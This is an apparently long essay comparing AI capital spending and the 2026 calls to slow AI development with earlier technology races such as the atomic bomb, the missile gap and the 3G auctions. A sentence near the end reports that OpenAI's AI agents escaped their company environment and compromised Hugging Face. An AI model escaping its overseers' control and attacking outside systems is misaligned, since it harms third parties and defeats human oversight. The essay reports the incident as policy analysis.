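Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. That total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

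All four forecasts rose between January and July, partly because memory chips became more expensive, so the shared rise isn't necessarily a sign of herding. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to the higher prices. Microsoft made its October cut because suppliers had delivered some capacity late, not because it had changed its mind about AI.

Executives rarely say that they are copying anyone. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He added that Google could use spare data centres for other things. In September 2025 Zuckerberg similarly said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk.

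Their reasoning doesn't require herding. Suppose that having too little capacity would cost a company four times as much as having too much. It should then build if the chance of strong demand is above 20%. Four companies in that position would all build even if none of them knew what the others were doing. Too little capacity would presumably cost so much partly because customers who can't get computing power from Google will get it from Microsoft or Amazon, which puts the companies in a race.

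In April 2026, Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that the company would spend significantly more in 2027, citing "unprecedented internal and external demand for AI compute resources" (Fortune, 2026).

### A contest without imitation

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* (2026) tries to estimate how much of this spending is excessive. It is a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue.

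A small example shows how such a contest leads to waste. Two companies compete for customers worth 100, and each wins a share equal to its share of their combined spending. If both spend 10, each wins 50 and keeps 40 after costs. But a company that raises its spending to 20 wins two-thirds of the customers and keeps about 47, so neither will stay at 10. They reach equilibrium when both spend 25, where each still wins 50 but keeps only 25. The extra 30 they spend between them wins neither company more customers, even though neither has copied the other or misjudged the market.

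Real data centres also create value, so some spending is worthwhile for society. Rungcharoenkitkul uses company accounts and disclosed deals to set the model's values, and finds that companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, which would mean a third of the money is excess. The figure rises to about three times when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers don't buy much more computing power when it gets cheaper. New capacity then creates few new uses for AI and mostly moves customers from one company to another, as in the example.

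The gap between 1.5 and three is large, and company accounts can't close it. They record what companies have spent and borrowed, but not the amount of AI that customers would buy at prices nobody has charged yet.

The model also covers what happens if revenue disappoints. Companies borrow to commit early, and some hold stakes in their own customers or suppliers. AI hardware has few other uses, so companies forced to sell it quickly get little for it, and those with more debt lose more. One company's failure can spread to others through these stakes. The paper compares the boom to America's canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom (Central Banking, *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*). The BIS had made a related argument in its annual report in June, warning that companies were all making the same bet because they expected only a handful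 to dominate (Fortune, 2026).

Revenue growth is the best argument against this gloomy view. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was $20 billion, up 63% from a year earlier, and its backlog of orders nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48% in the third quarter to $33.2 billion. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, also reports strong cloud growth at both companies. An analyst at the bank Jefferies, quoted by Tom's Hardware, thought such growth justified the capital spending.

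Some of this demand comes from companies that the sellers finance. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft said that about 45% of its backlog of commercial contracts came from OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake. More generally, Buntz describes how suppliers help customers buy from them and how those sales then encourage everyone to build more.

Companies can also over-invest when demand is strong. Traffic on Britain's railways grew for decades after the mania of the 1840s, but many investors in the lines lost money. Revenue growth is a reason for all four companies to build more than they did in 2025, but it doesn't show that they should build as much as they are.

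### Do investors herd?

Share prices make cascades less likely among investors. When people buy a company's shares, the price rises until the shares are no longer a bargain on public evidence alone. Another investor then has no reason to copy the buyers unless her own research is also favourable, so each purchase still reveals new information. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe an important exception, from work by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky. If nobody knows how well informed the other investors are, poorly informed people can mistake each other for experts and push the price far from its proper level. AI may well fit this exception, since few outsiders can tell whether OpenAI's early backers understood the technology or were lucky.

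Fund managers have a simpler reason to conform. If a manager's pay depends on how she performs against an index full of AI shares, selling them puts her income at risk, whatever she thinks of AI.

In a model by Taschereau-Dumouchel (2020), investors don't yet know how productive a new technology is, so they judge it partly by how much others are investing. If the technology is poor but their first impressions are favourable and very similar, they all invest, take the high investment as evidence of quality, and invest more. First impressions of AI are likely to be similar because everybody can try the same chatbots.

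However, shareholders and lenders have reached different conclusions about the AI industry. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, found that companies were starting to pay for AI with debt instead of their own cash, and that share prices were far higher than debt prices implied.

Shareholders became more critical in October 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost $500 billion in market value after reporting its results, as its advertising business slowed, and Amazon and Meta lost value too, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, described demand for AI as hot and the spending on it as "monstrous". Alphabet and Amazon left their spending forecasts unchanged, so they weren't simply doing what investors wanted.

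### What would show imitation

The BIS model fits the spending without assuming any imitation, but that doesn't rule imitation out, and budgets alone can't show whether it occurred. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that researchers can try to remove the effects of public news from investment data, but any remaining similarity could still come from cascades, reputation or pay. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to know what the investors expected. Experimenters met the same problem in the laboratory. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Kariv (2004) had to find out people's beliefs as well as their choices.

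The best evidence of why an AI company followed a rival would be its internal forecasts from just before and just after the rival's announcement. If a company expected weak demand but raised both its forecast and its budget after Amazon raised its own budget, that would suggest it was learning from Amazon. If it raised its budget without raising its forecast, it was probably racing or protecting somebody's reputation, and the board minutes might show which.

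Researchers without access to board papers could look for events that change a company's capacity without revealing anything about demand for AI. When Microsoft's suppliers deliver late, for example, its rivals face less competition but learn nothing about demand. If they then change their plans, they are probably responding to competition. Researchers could also study organisations that don't compete with Amazon, such as hospital groups or universities. If these buy more computing power after Amazon raises its budget, and neither prices nor public news can explain it, they are probably treating Amazon's budget as evidence.

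### Research on one approach

AI researchers may herd too. Most leading developers build large language models and improve them mainly by adding computing power, data and training. In 2020 Joel Klinger and colleagues studied online preprints and found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening, and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) shows how easily people read other people's choices as evidence. Levin and Maas asked whether AGI was close enough for a crash programme like the Manhattan Project to succeed. They thought it probably was not, partly because no AI lab had even a few billion dollars a year, rich technology companies were not investing heavily, and no government seemed to have started a crash programme. They took this apparent consensus as "significant evidence" about what the companies and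 governments knew.

That inference is sound only if the companies and governments reached their views independently. If each was holding back partly because the others were, their inaction was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The same problem arises when companies spend heavily. Levin and Maas put a modern Manhattan Project at about $80 billion a year and thought an effort on that scale would be beyond private companies. Each of the four technology companies now spends well over that. Someone who reasoned the same way today would conclude that AGI must be close, but would again be assuming that the companies had made their decisions independently.

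Researchers can also converge without copying anyone. Suppose five labs can each choose a popular approach with a 60% chance of reaching AGI or an unpopular one with an independent 20% chance, and the labs whose approach works share the prize equally. If all five take the popular approach, each can expect 12% of the prize. A lab that switched could expect only 10.4%, so none switches, even though one switch would raise the chance that at least one lab succeeds from 60% to 68%. Shared equipment strengthens the effect. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, and today's chips suit language models very well.

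The best-known dissenters are Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Sutskever said in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as Buntz reports. He compared them to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but is lost in a real job. He wants systems that can learn a new job about as efficiently as a person. LeCun wants "world models", which learn how the world works from video and other sensory data and predict the results of actions rather than the next word.

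Events since then have weakened the claim that the current approach is reaching its limits. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to learn games without instructions, in the setup that let it keep its reasoning. The approach has also changed a good deal, because developers now rely heavily on training models by trial and error as well as on making them bigger. Researchers can see all these results, so a long-lasting wrong cascade is less likely in AI research than among firms that see only each other's choices.

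Dissenters can be valuable even if they are probably wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues model overconfident entrepreneurs who trust their own information too much. These entrepreneurs often do worse as a result, but everyone who comes later learns from what they tried. Investors have put billions of dollars into Sutskever's and LeCun's dissenting companies, though this is tiny compared with the budgets of the companies they disagree with.

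### How policies spread between governments

When a policy spreads from one government to another, political scientists call it policy diffusion. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four causes. A government may learn from another's results, compete with it, imitate it to look like it, or give in to pressure from a more powerful government. They studied smoking restrictions in 675 American cities and found signs of all four. Imitation of larger cities faded quickly, while the other effects lasted longer.

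National AI strategies spread fast. Canada published one in March 2017, and about 75 countries had one by the end of 2023. China, France and Germany followed Canada within two years, too soon for its results to have guided them. Competition probably mattered more, since China's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 gave other governments a reason to respond. Governments also reacted to the same news. South Korea's government promised about $860 million for AI research in March 2016, within days of watching Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul.

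The European Union put mild pressure on its members to publish AI strategies. In 2018 it urged them all to do so by the middle of 2019, but it couldn't punish those that didn't, and by the middle of 2021 only about 20 of the 27 had. The United States pushed much harder on export controls, and in 2023, after long American lobbying, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

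Researchers could measure imitation by comparing the texts of countries' AI strategies. A small country that copied a large one's goals without the money or researchers to pursue them would probably be imitating, while one that copied only the programmes that had worked elsewhere would be learning.

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, spread in a similar way. Britain announced the first on 26 October 2023, and the United States announced its own six days later, on the first day of the Bletchley summit. Both governments had been preparing for the same summit and worrying about the same models, and six days gave the United States no time to learn from Britain's institute and little time to copy it. Japan followed in February 2024. That May, ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to build a network of these institutes, and South Korea and Canada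 launched theirs in November.

Countries had a practical reason to join the network, because an institute is more useful when it can share tests with others, and a country without one has less say in how the rest test models. But some of the similarity between institutes was superficial. Britain had set aside £100 million for its work on AI safety, while Congress initially gave the American institute up to $10 million. A government that mainly wants to be seen to act can give an institute the same name for much less money than it takes to build similar laboratories.

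In June 2025 the United States followed Britain in dropping "safety" from the name of its AI safety institute, but Japan, South Korea and Canada all kept the word that year. This is weak evidence that those three governments did not set up their institutes mainly to resemble the American and British ones, because if they had, we would expect them to have quickly changed the names too.

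## Earlier technology races: what rivals believed and what was true

Rivals race partly because of what they believe about each other, and they seldom find out at the time whether they were right. Nobody outside the Chinese government can yet check most of what US officials believe about China's plans for AGI. The archives for several older races have opened, so historians can compare what each side believed with what the other was doing.

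### The German atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled to America feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might have a two-year lead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America's would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and might have started sooner. He seems to have been sincere, but the warning was also an argument for speeding up his own work.

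According to Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, the two sides were almost exactly level until the end of 1941. A 150-page report then urged the German army's weapons office to move to industrial production. The office refused because a bomb was a distant prospect and the army was short of materials. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) gives the more familiar version, that Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942. Walker traces the June date to the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who after the war exaggerated the importance of a meeting he attended. The army had decided more than six months earlier, so the race Compton feared was already over when he wrote his memo.

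The Germans also judged their rivals by themselves. They thought a bomb would take too long to build and concluded that nobody else was likely to manage it either. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, they didn't believe it. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes Heisenberg's guess that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities.

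The Allies were slow to learn that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final while there was still some definite possibility that it was wrong. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that searched German laboratories behind the advancing Allied armies, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves apparently had doubts about this until the following spring.

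Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once the German threat had gone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In his memoir, *Rotblat Account*, he lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

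The project's leaders had already found other purposes for it. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. IEER's *Always the target* reports that officials had discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943, without telling the scientists. According to the minutes of the May 1943 meeting, one reason for preferring Japan was that the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode.

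Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable. A German monopoly on atomic bombs would have been so terrible that even a 10% chance of one could justify the spending, which peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the race mistaken but agrees that the scientists were right to begin in 1942. Their reasons for continuing in 1945 had little to do with their reasons for starting, and nobody had decided in advance what evidence would justify stopping.

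### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme.

They had no solid evidence for that number. The journalist Fred Kaplan explains its origin in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of CIA documents and histories. The agencies had previously predicted that the Soviets would build about 500 long-range bombers, roughly the number needed to attack all the targets that American analysts had imagined for them. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force intelligence predicted the same number of ICBMs instead.

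A later estimate, which the agencies finished in February 1960, forecast how many launchers the Soviets would have. Analysts worked out the true numbers later in the decade:

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Several people and institutions gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force's best argument for more bombers and missiles was that the Soviet force was large. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington was preparing to run for president and attacked the government over the supposed missile gap. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, helped them by boasting in 1959 that his country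 was mass-producing ICBMs. He knew this was false, but his claim encouraged America to build the force that most threatened his country.

In 1960 the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Air Force expected about 200. Few people took the lower figure seriously, partly because the Army and Navy had such an obvious motive for giving it, but even that figure was more than ten times too high.

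Even careful analysts couldn't correct for information they never received. The RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, got its estimates from the Air Force. Its staff tested their conclusions against smaller Soviet attacks, of 150 or 250 missiles, and thought this was more than reasonable. They didn't know that other agencies were predicting 50. Daniel Ellsberg, who was at RAND, was then working on his theory of how people behave when they don't know the odds.

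The CIA had evidence against the missile gap. By August 1958 it had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, and Convair had found from experience that a missile needed at least 20 before it was ready for use. But analysts could not tell a small programme from a large one they had failed to find. Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower had stopped their flights for 16 months to avoid provoking Moscow. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable coverage than all 24 spy plane flights combined. Later satellite photographs of one suspected missile site after another showed nothing there. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

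In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which contains the declassified text, records that the Air Force still believed there were about 50. Ellsberg later wrote that the estimate had given the Soviets "exactly four" ICBMs, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats the claim, but analysts established that number only afterwards. With photographs to work from, the analysts also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for the middle of 1963, a range that included the true number, 91.

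The news reached the press within four days, but it did not stop the American build-up. The United States had started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes after Sputnik, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs. Khrushchev's bluff had failed, and in 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to make up for his lack of ICBMs.

The CIA's *History of the ‘Missile Gap’* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the impression Soviet rockets made on everyone. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so. But Sputnik was real, and the Soviets did eventually build a large missile force, as Americans in 1957 had expected, though they were wrong about how fast. A later estimate published by the State Department put the force at 205 to 235 launchers by the middle of 1964.

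### Germ weapons and a broken treaty

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. America also gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its generals doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle.

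Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States negotiated the final wording and removed a British provision for on-site inspections. Countries began signing the treaty in April 1972. A few months earlier, Soviet leaders had secretly approved a massive expansion of their own programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities. In a crisis, its factories could have begun producing thousands of tonnes of biological weapons within a year.

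Soviet distrust of America was part of the reason. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes briefings in which the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing germ weapons. A Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had added to the distrust by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret programme, even after Nixon's announcement. Leitenberg interviewed former officials and concluded that the reports had not affected the Soviet decision.

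Ambition also played a part. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money for modern genetics, in which his country lagged badly, and a foreign threat helped him make his case, as one had helped Lanphier. He reportedly explained that the party would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political backing.

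The West suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. No insider defected until 1989, 14 years after the treaty banning biological weapons took effect. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to 15 times, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. When Leitenberg wrote, Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

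The Soviet Union took advantage of American restraint, so anyone who distrusted its signature was right, and the treaty failed where it depended on Soviet honesty. It is less clear that America should have kept its germ weapons. No Soviet germ weapon could reach the United States apart from Alaska, and America did not restart its programme after learning that the Soviet Union had cheated. Its European allies were in more danger, but American germ weapons would hardly have protected them better than nuclear weapons did. Nixon's decision to give up the weapons made sense whatever the Soviet Union did.

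### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981, Japan's trade ministry invited foreign experts to Tokyo and announced a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would reason logically, draw on large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, so many people assumed the ministry would succeed again. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that America could lose its lead in the most important technology of the age.

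British delegates came home from Tokyo alarmed, and in 1983 their government launched the Alvey Programme, which spent about £350 million of public and private money on computing research. American computer companies set up a joint research body, and Congress relaxed competition law to make such partnerships easier. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a Strategic Computing Initiative that spent about $1 billion over ten years. In their 2002 history of the initiative, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman write that DARPA was already planning a similar effort and that the Japanese threat helped it win support in Congress.

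Japan's project was less formidable than its announcement suggested. It spent roughly ¥54 billion, a little over $400 million, well below what Britain and America together spent in response. It built fast parallel machines that ran programs written in formal logic, but few people wanted them because ordinary computers were improving so quickly that specialised ones soon lost their advantage. None of them could hold the conversations the project had promised. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

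The Japanese were honest about their plans. They published them, invited foreigners to take part and seem to have believed in their goals. Foreign governments assumed that Japan could do what it hoped to do, an easy mistake to make about a country that had just won a different contest. They also copied Japan's goal as well as its sense of urgency, and spent much of their money on AI that relied on hand-written rules and logic, an approach that did not lead to today's language models.

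Some of the British and American money trained researchers and paid for useful work on chips and parallel computing. By the time the Japanese project ended, the foreign programmes had already shrunk or finished for unrelated reasons, and nobody ever declared the race a mistake.

### The 3G auctions

In 2000, European governments sold licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which would bring the internet to phones. The British auction raised £22.5 billion, several times what officials had expected. Germany raised about €50.8 billion. Paul Klemperer, an economist who helped to design the British auction, compared the results in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2002):

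| Country | Month (2000) | Bidders | Licences | Euros raised per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | April | 13 | 5 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July | 6 | 5 | 170 |
| Germany | August | 7 | 6 | 615 |
| Italy | October | 6 | 5 | 240 |
| Austria | November | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | December | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The companies soon regretted the expense. Handsets arrived late, and customers showed little interest in mobile data until smartphones spread several years later. The Finnish company Sonera wrote off about €4.3 billion in 2002, mostly on a German venture with Spain's Telefónica. Britain's mmO2 lost about £10 billion the following year, largely because it cut the value of its licences and past acquisitions. Two of the six German winners never established a network and eventually lost their licences without a refund.

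The number and strength of rivals affected licence prices more than the falling stock market did. The market explains some of the drop in prices over the year, but not why bidders paid so little in the Netherlands in July and so much in Germany in August. In the Netherlands, five established operators competed for five licences, which deterred nearly everyone else from bidding.

An established operator could rationally pay far more for a 3G licence than 3G was worth. Suppose its existing business is worth €10 billion but will collapse without a licence, and 3G adds only €2 billion. It should then bid up to €12 billion. If it wins at €11 billion, it is €9 billion worse off than before the auction, and its accountants may later write off that amount, but without the licence it would have lost €10 billion.

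Sonera and Telefónica were new to Germany and had no such business to protect, so their loss looks much more like misjudgement. Newcomers' optimistic bids also set the price that established operators had to beat. Companies that build AI data centres may be in a similar position if some are defending a search engine or a cloud business against rivals who expect too much.

German bidders also spent money that bought them nothing. When the seventh bidder dropped out, the remaining six could have taken a licence each for a total of roughly €30 billion. The largest companies kept bidding, hoping to drive out one more rival, but gave up after adding about €20 billion to the total. All six got the same licences they could have had earlier. The extra money went to taxpayers, whereas a company that builds too many data centres uses up chips, concrete and electricity.

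### A pause that held

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease, for example by putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. As far as anyone knows, academic laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger.

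Several conditions made this pause easier than most. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their leaders knew each other. Most depended on public money, so a scientist who defied the pause risked his grants as well as his reputation. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, so nobody had to give up a career or even a research programme. The biologists also found a way to make the work safer by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. No company had yet built a business on the technique, and the first to do so, Genentech, was not founded until 1976.

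Berg stressed the last condition in *Nature* in 2008. He wrote that most of the scientists had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, but that by then many biologists worked for companies with commercial interests to protect.

The feared diseases never appeared, and governments relaxed the rules over the following years. Perhaps the biologists had been too worried, but finding out delayed their work only briefly. In the same years, however, the Soviet Union was expanding its weapons programme specifically to use the new genetics. Nobody knows whether its secret laboratories observed the pause. Scientists who worked openly could check whether their colleagues were keeping their word, but they could not check what a military institute was doing.

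### Famous mistakes and forgotten successes

These cases are a biased sample, because false alarms make better stories than correct warnings, which soon look like common sense. Suppose that 60 of 100 fears about a rival are right, and that historians make half of the false alarms famous but only a tenth of the correct fears. The famous cases would then be 20 false alarms and six correct fears. A reader who knew only those cases would conclude that such fears are wrong more than three-quarters of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

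The same bias affects stories of restraint. People who want to slow AI often cite Asilomar but seldom mention the scientists who, in 2015, urged caution about editing the genes of human embryos. Three years later, He Jiankui announced in China that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited.

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. Kaplan reports that the head of naval intelligence, who had worked on the American bomb, refused for years to believe it because he could not imagine that anyone else had the brains to build one. The Navy was badly wrong about the Soviet bomb but later came closer than the Air Force on Soviet missiles, so its low estimates may have owed as much to habit and budgets as to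 insight.

American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers also went from too high to too low. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist who had helped spread alarm in the 1950s, reviewed the official forecasts in a 1974 article, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* He found that from 1962 onwards, officials had usually predicted too few Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter was defending high military spending, but his figures came from the Pentagon's published statements. The underestimates lasted longer than the earlier overestimates, but hardly anyone outside the field remembers them.

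*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* concedes that racing to build a new weapon is not always a mistake. *Are you really in a race?* applies the bomb and missile stories to AGI as cautionary tales. The stories show that brilliant, well-meaning people can be wrong about a rival for years, but we can't tell from them how often this happens or whether it is happening now.

### How AI differs

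AI companies can see that they have rivals, since anyone can use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and both companies say openly what they are trying to build. The nearest parallel to the fear of a German bomb is therefore a narrower belief, held by some American officials, that China's government is racing to build AGI.

Private ownership makes an AI race harder to call off. President Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order, because the government paid for all of it and was the only customer. AI companies have customers, shareholders and debts. Even if American intelligence proved that China had lost interest in AGI, Google would still be competing with Microsoft. The sums are also larger. The four big technology companies plan capital spending in 2026 equal to more than 2% of American GDP, about five times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, although some of the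 money goes abroad or to things other than AI.

Commercial use also reveals capabilities sooner. Rivals can test an AI model the day a company starts selling it, whereas the Soviet Union kept its missiles out of reach. The 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that countries could fake AI advances and provoke others into wasteful imitation. Faking an advance is now harder with a model that the public can use. It is still possible with one that a company or an army keeps private, and the most capable models are kept private for some time.

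Rivals also copy AI quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, even with spies inside Los Alamos. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first previewed a reasoning model. Racing gains less if the lead lasts only months, which weakens the case for accepting great danger to win. People who expect AI to speed up its own development would argue that a few months could be decisive. The earlier races can't settle this disagreement, because weapons such as missiles did not help design their successors.

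Finally, the bomb's builders mainly feared what an enemy would do with it, but AI developers also have to fear that they might lose control of their own product. A country that sprints because it wrongly believes a rival is close behind wastes money in a missile race, and in an AI race it also needlessly risks everyone's safety.

### Lessons that survive

The cases still show how people form beliefs about rivals, even though the sample is biased. Compton, the German physicists and the head of naval intelligence all judged a rival by looking at themselves. This is a natural way to fill a gap in the evidence, and it produced errors in both directions. An American who is sure that China will never slow down, because America wouldn't in its place, is reasoning the same way, and although he may be right, his reasoning isn't based on evidence about China.

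Officials should ask who gains from an estimate, without assuming that a self-interested estimate is false. The Air Force had an interest in high numbers and the Army in low ones, and both were reasons to look for independent evidence. AI companies that ask for government help against China are in a similar position to Convair and Ovchinnikov, and so are companies that would profit if their rivals had to slow down. RAND's analysts saw only one agency's numbers, which is a simpler problem and easier to fix.

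Inspection resolved uncertainty about rivals' weapons better than argument did. US intelligence agencies disputed Soviet missile numbers for four years, and photographs settled most of the matter in a few months. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and nobody could prove that the Soviet Union was cheating until a scientist defected. AI development is easier to observe than a biological weapons programme but harder than missiles, because satellites can detect a large data centre and its power supply but can't show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

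The most useful warning is that a programme can continue after the truth about its rival comes out. The Manhattan Project continued without a German rival, and America went on building missiles after the gap had vanished. By then each programme had new purposes and many people whose jobs depended on it. A government that starts an AGI project because of China should therefore write down in advance what evidence about China would make it slow down or stop, and who will check for it. The same applies to a company that says it is racing only because others are.

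## The calls of 2026 to slow down: four explanations tested

For years AI companies have said that they race only because their rivals do. In 2026 their leaders and staff began to ask publicly for a way to slow everyone down. Their reasons affect what we should expect from them next. If new evidence persuaded them, more evidence should bring more restraint. If they were preparing for regulators and shareholders, the restraint should stop where it starts to cost them money.

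### From Davos to the Paris Call

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace would be better for society but would take coordination. Amodei, on the same stage, said he would also like more time, but that an enforceable agreement with rival countries would be very hard to get. In July Hassabis proposed a body to set standards and test frontier models across the industry. Other AI leaders endorsed the idea, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

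On 28 July employees of several frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time", that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement. By 19 September it had 1,386 signatures.

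That summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment the company had set up for them and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, as Curi and colleagues report.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay warning that no company could responsibly keep going at full speed for much longer. He wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". On the same day OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". On 8 September Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within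 a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

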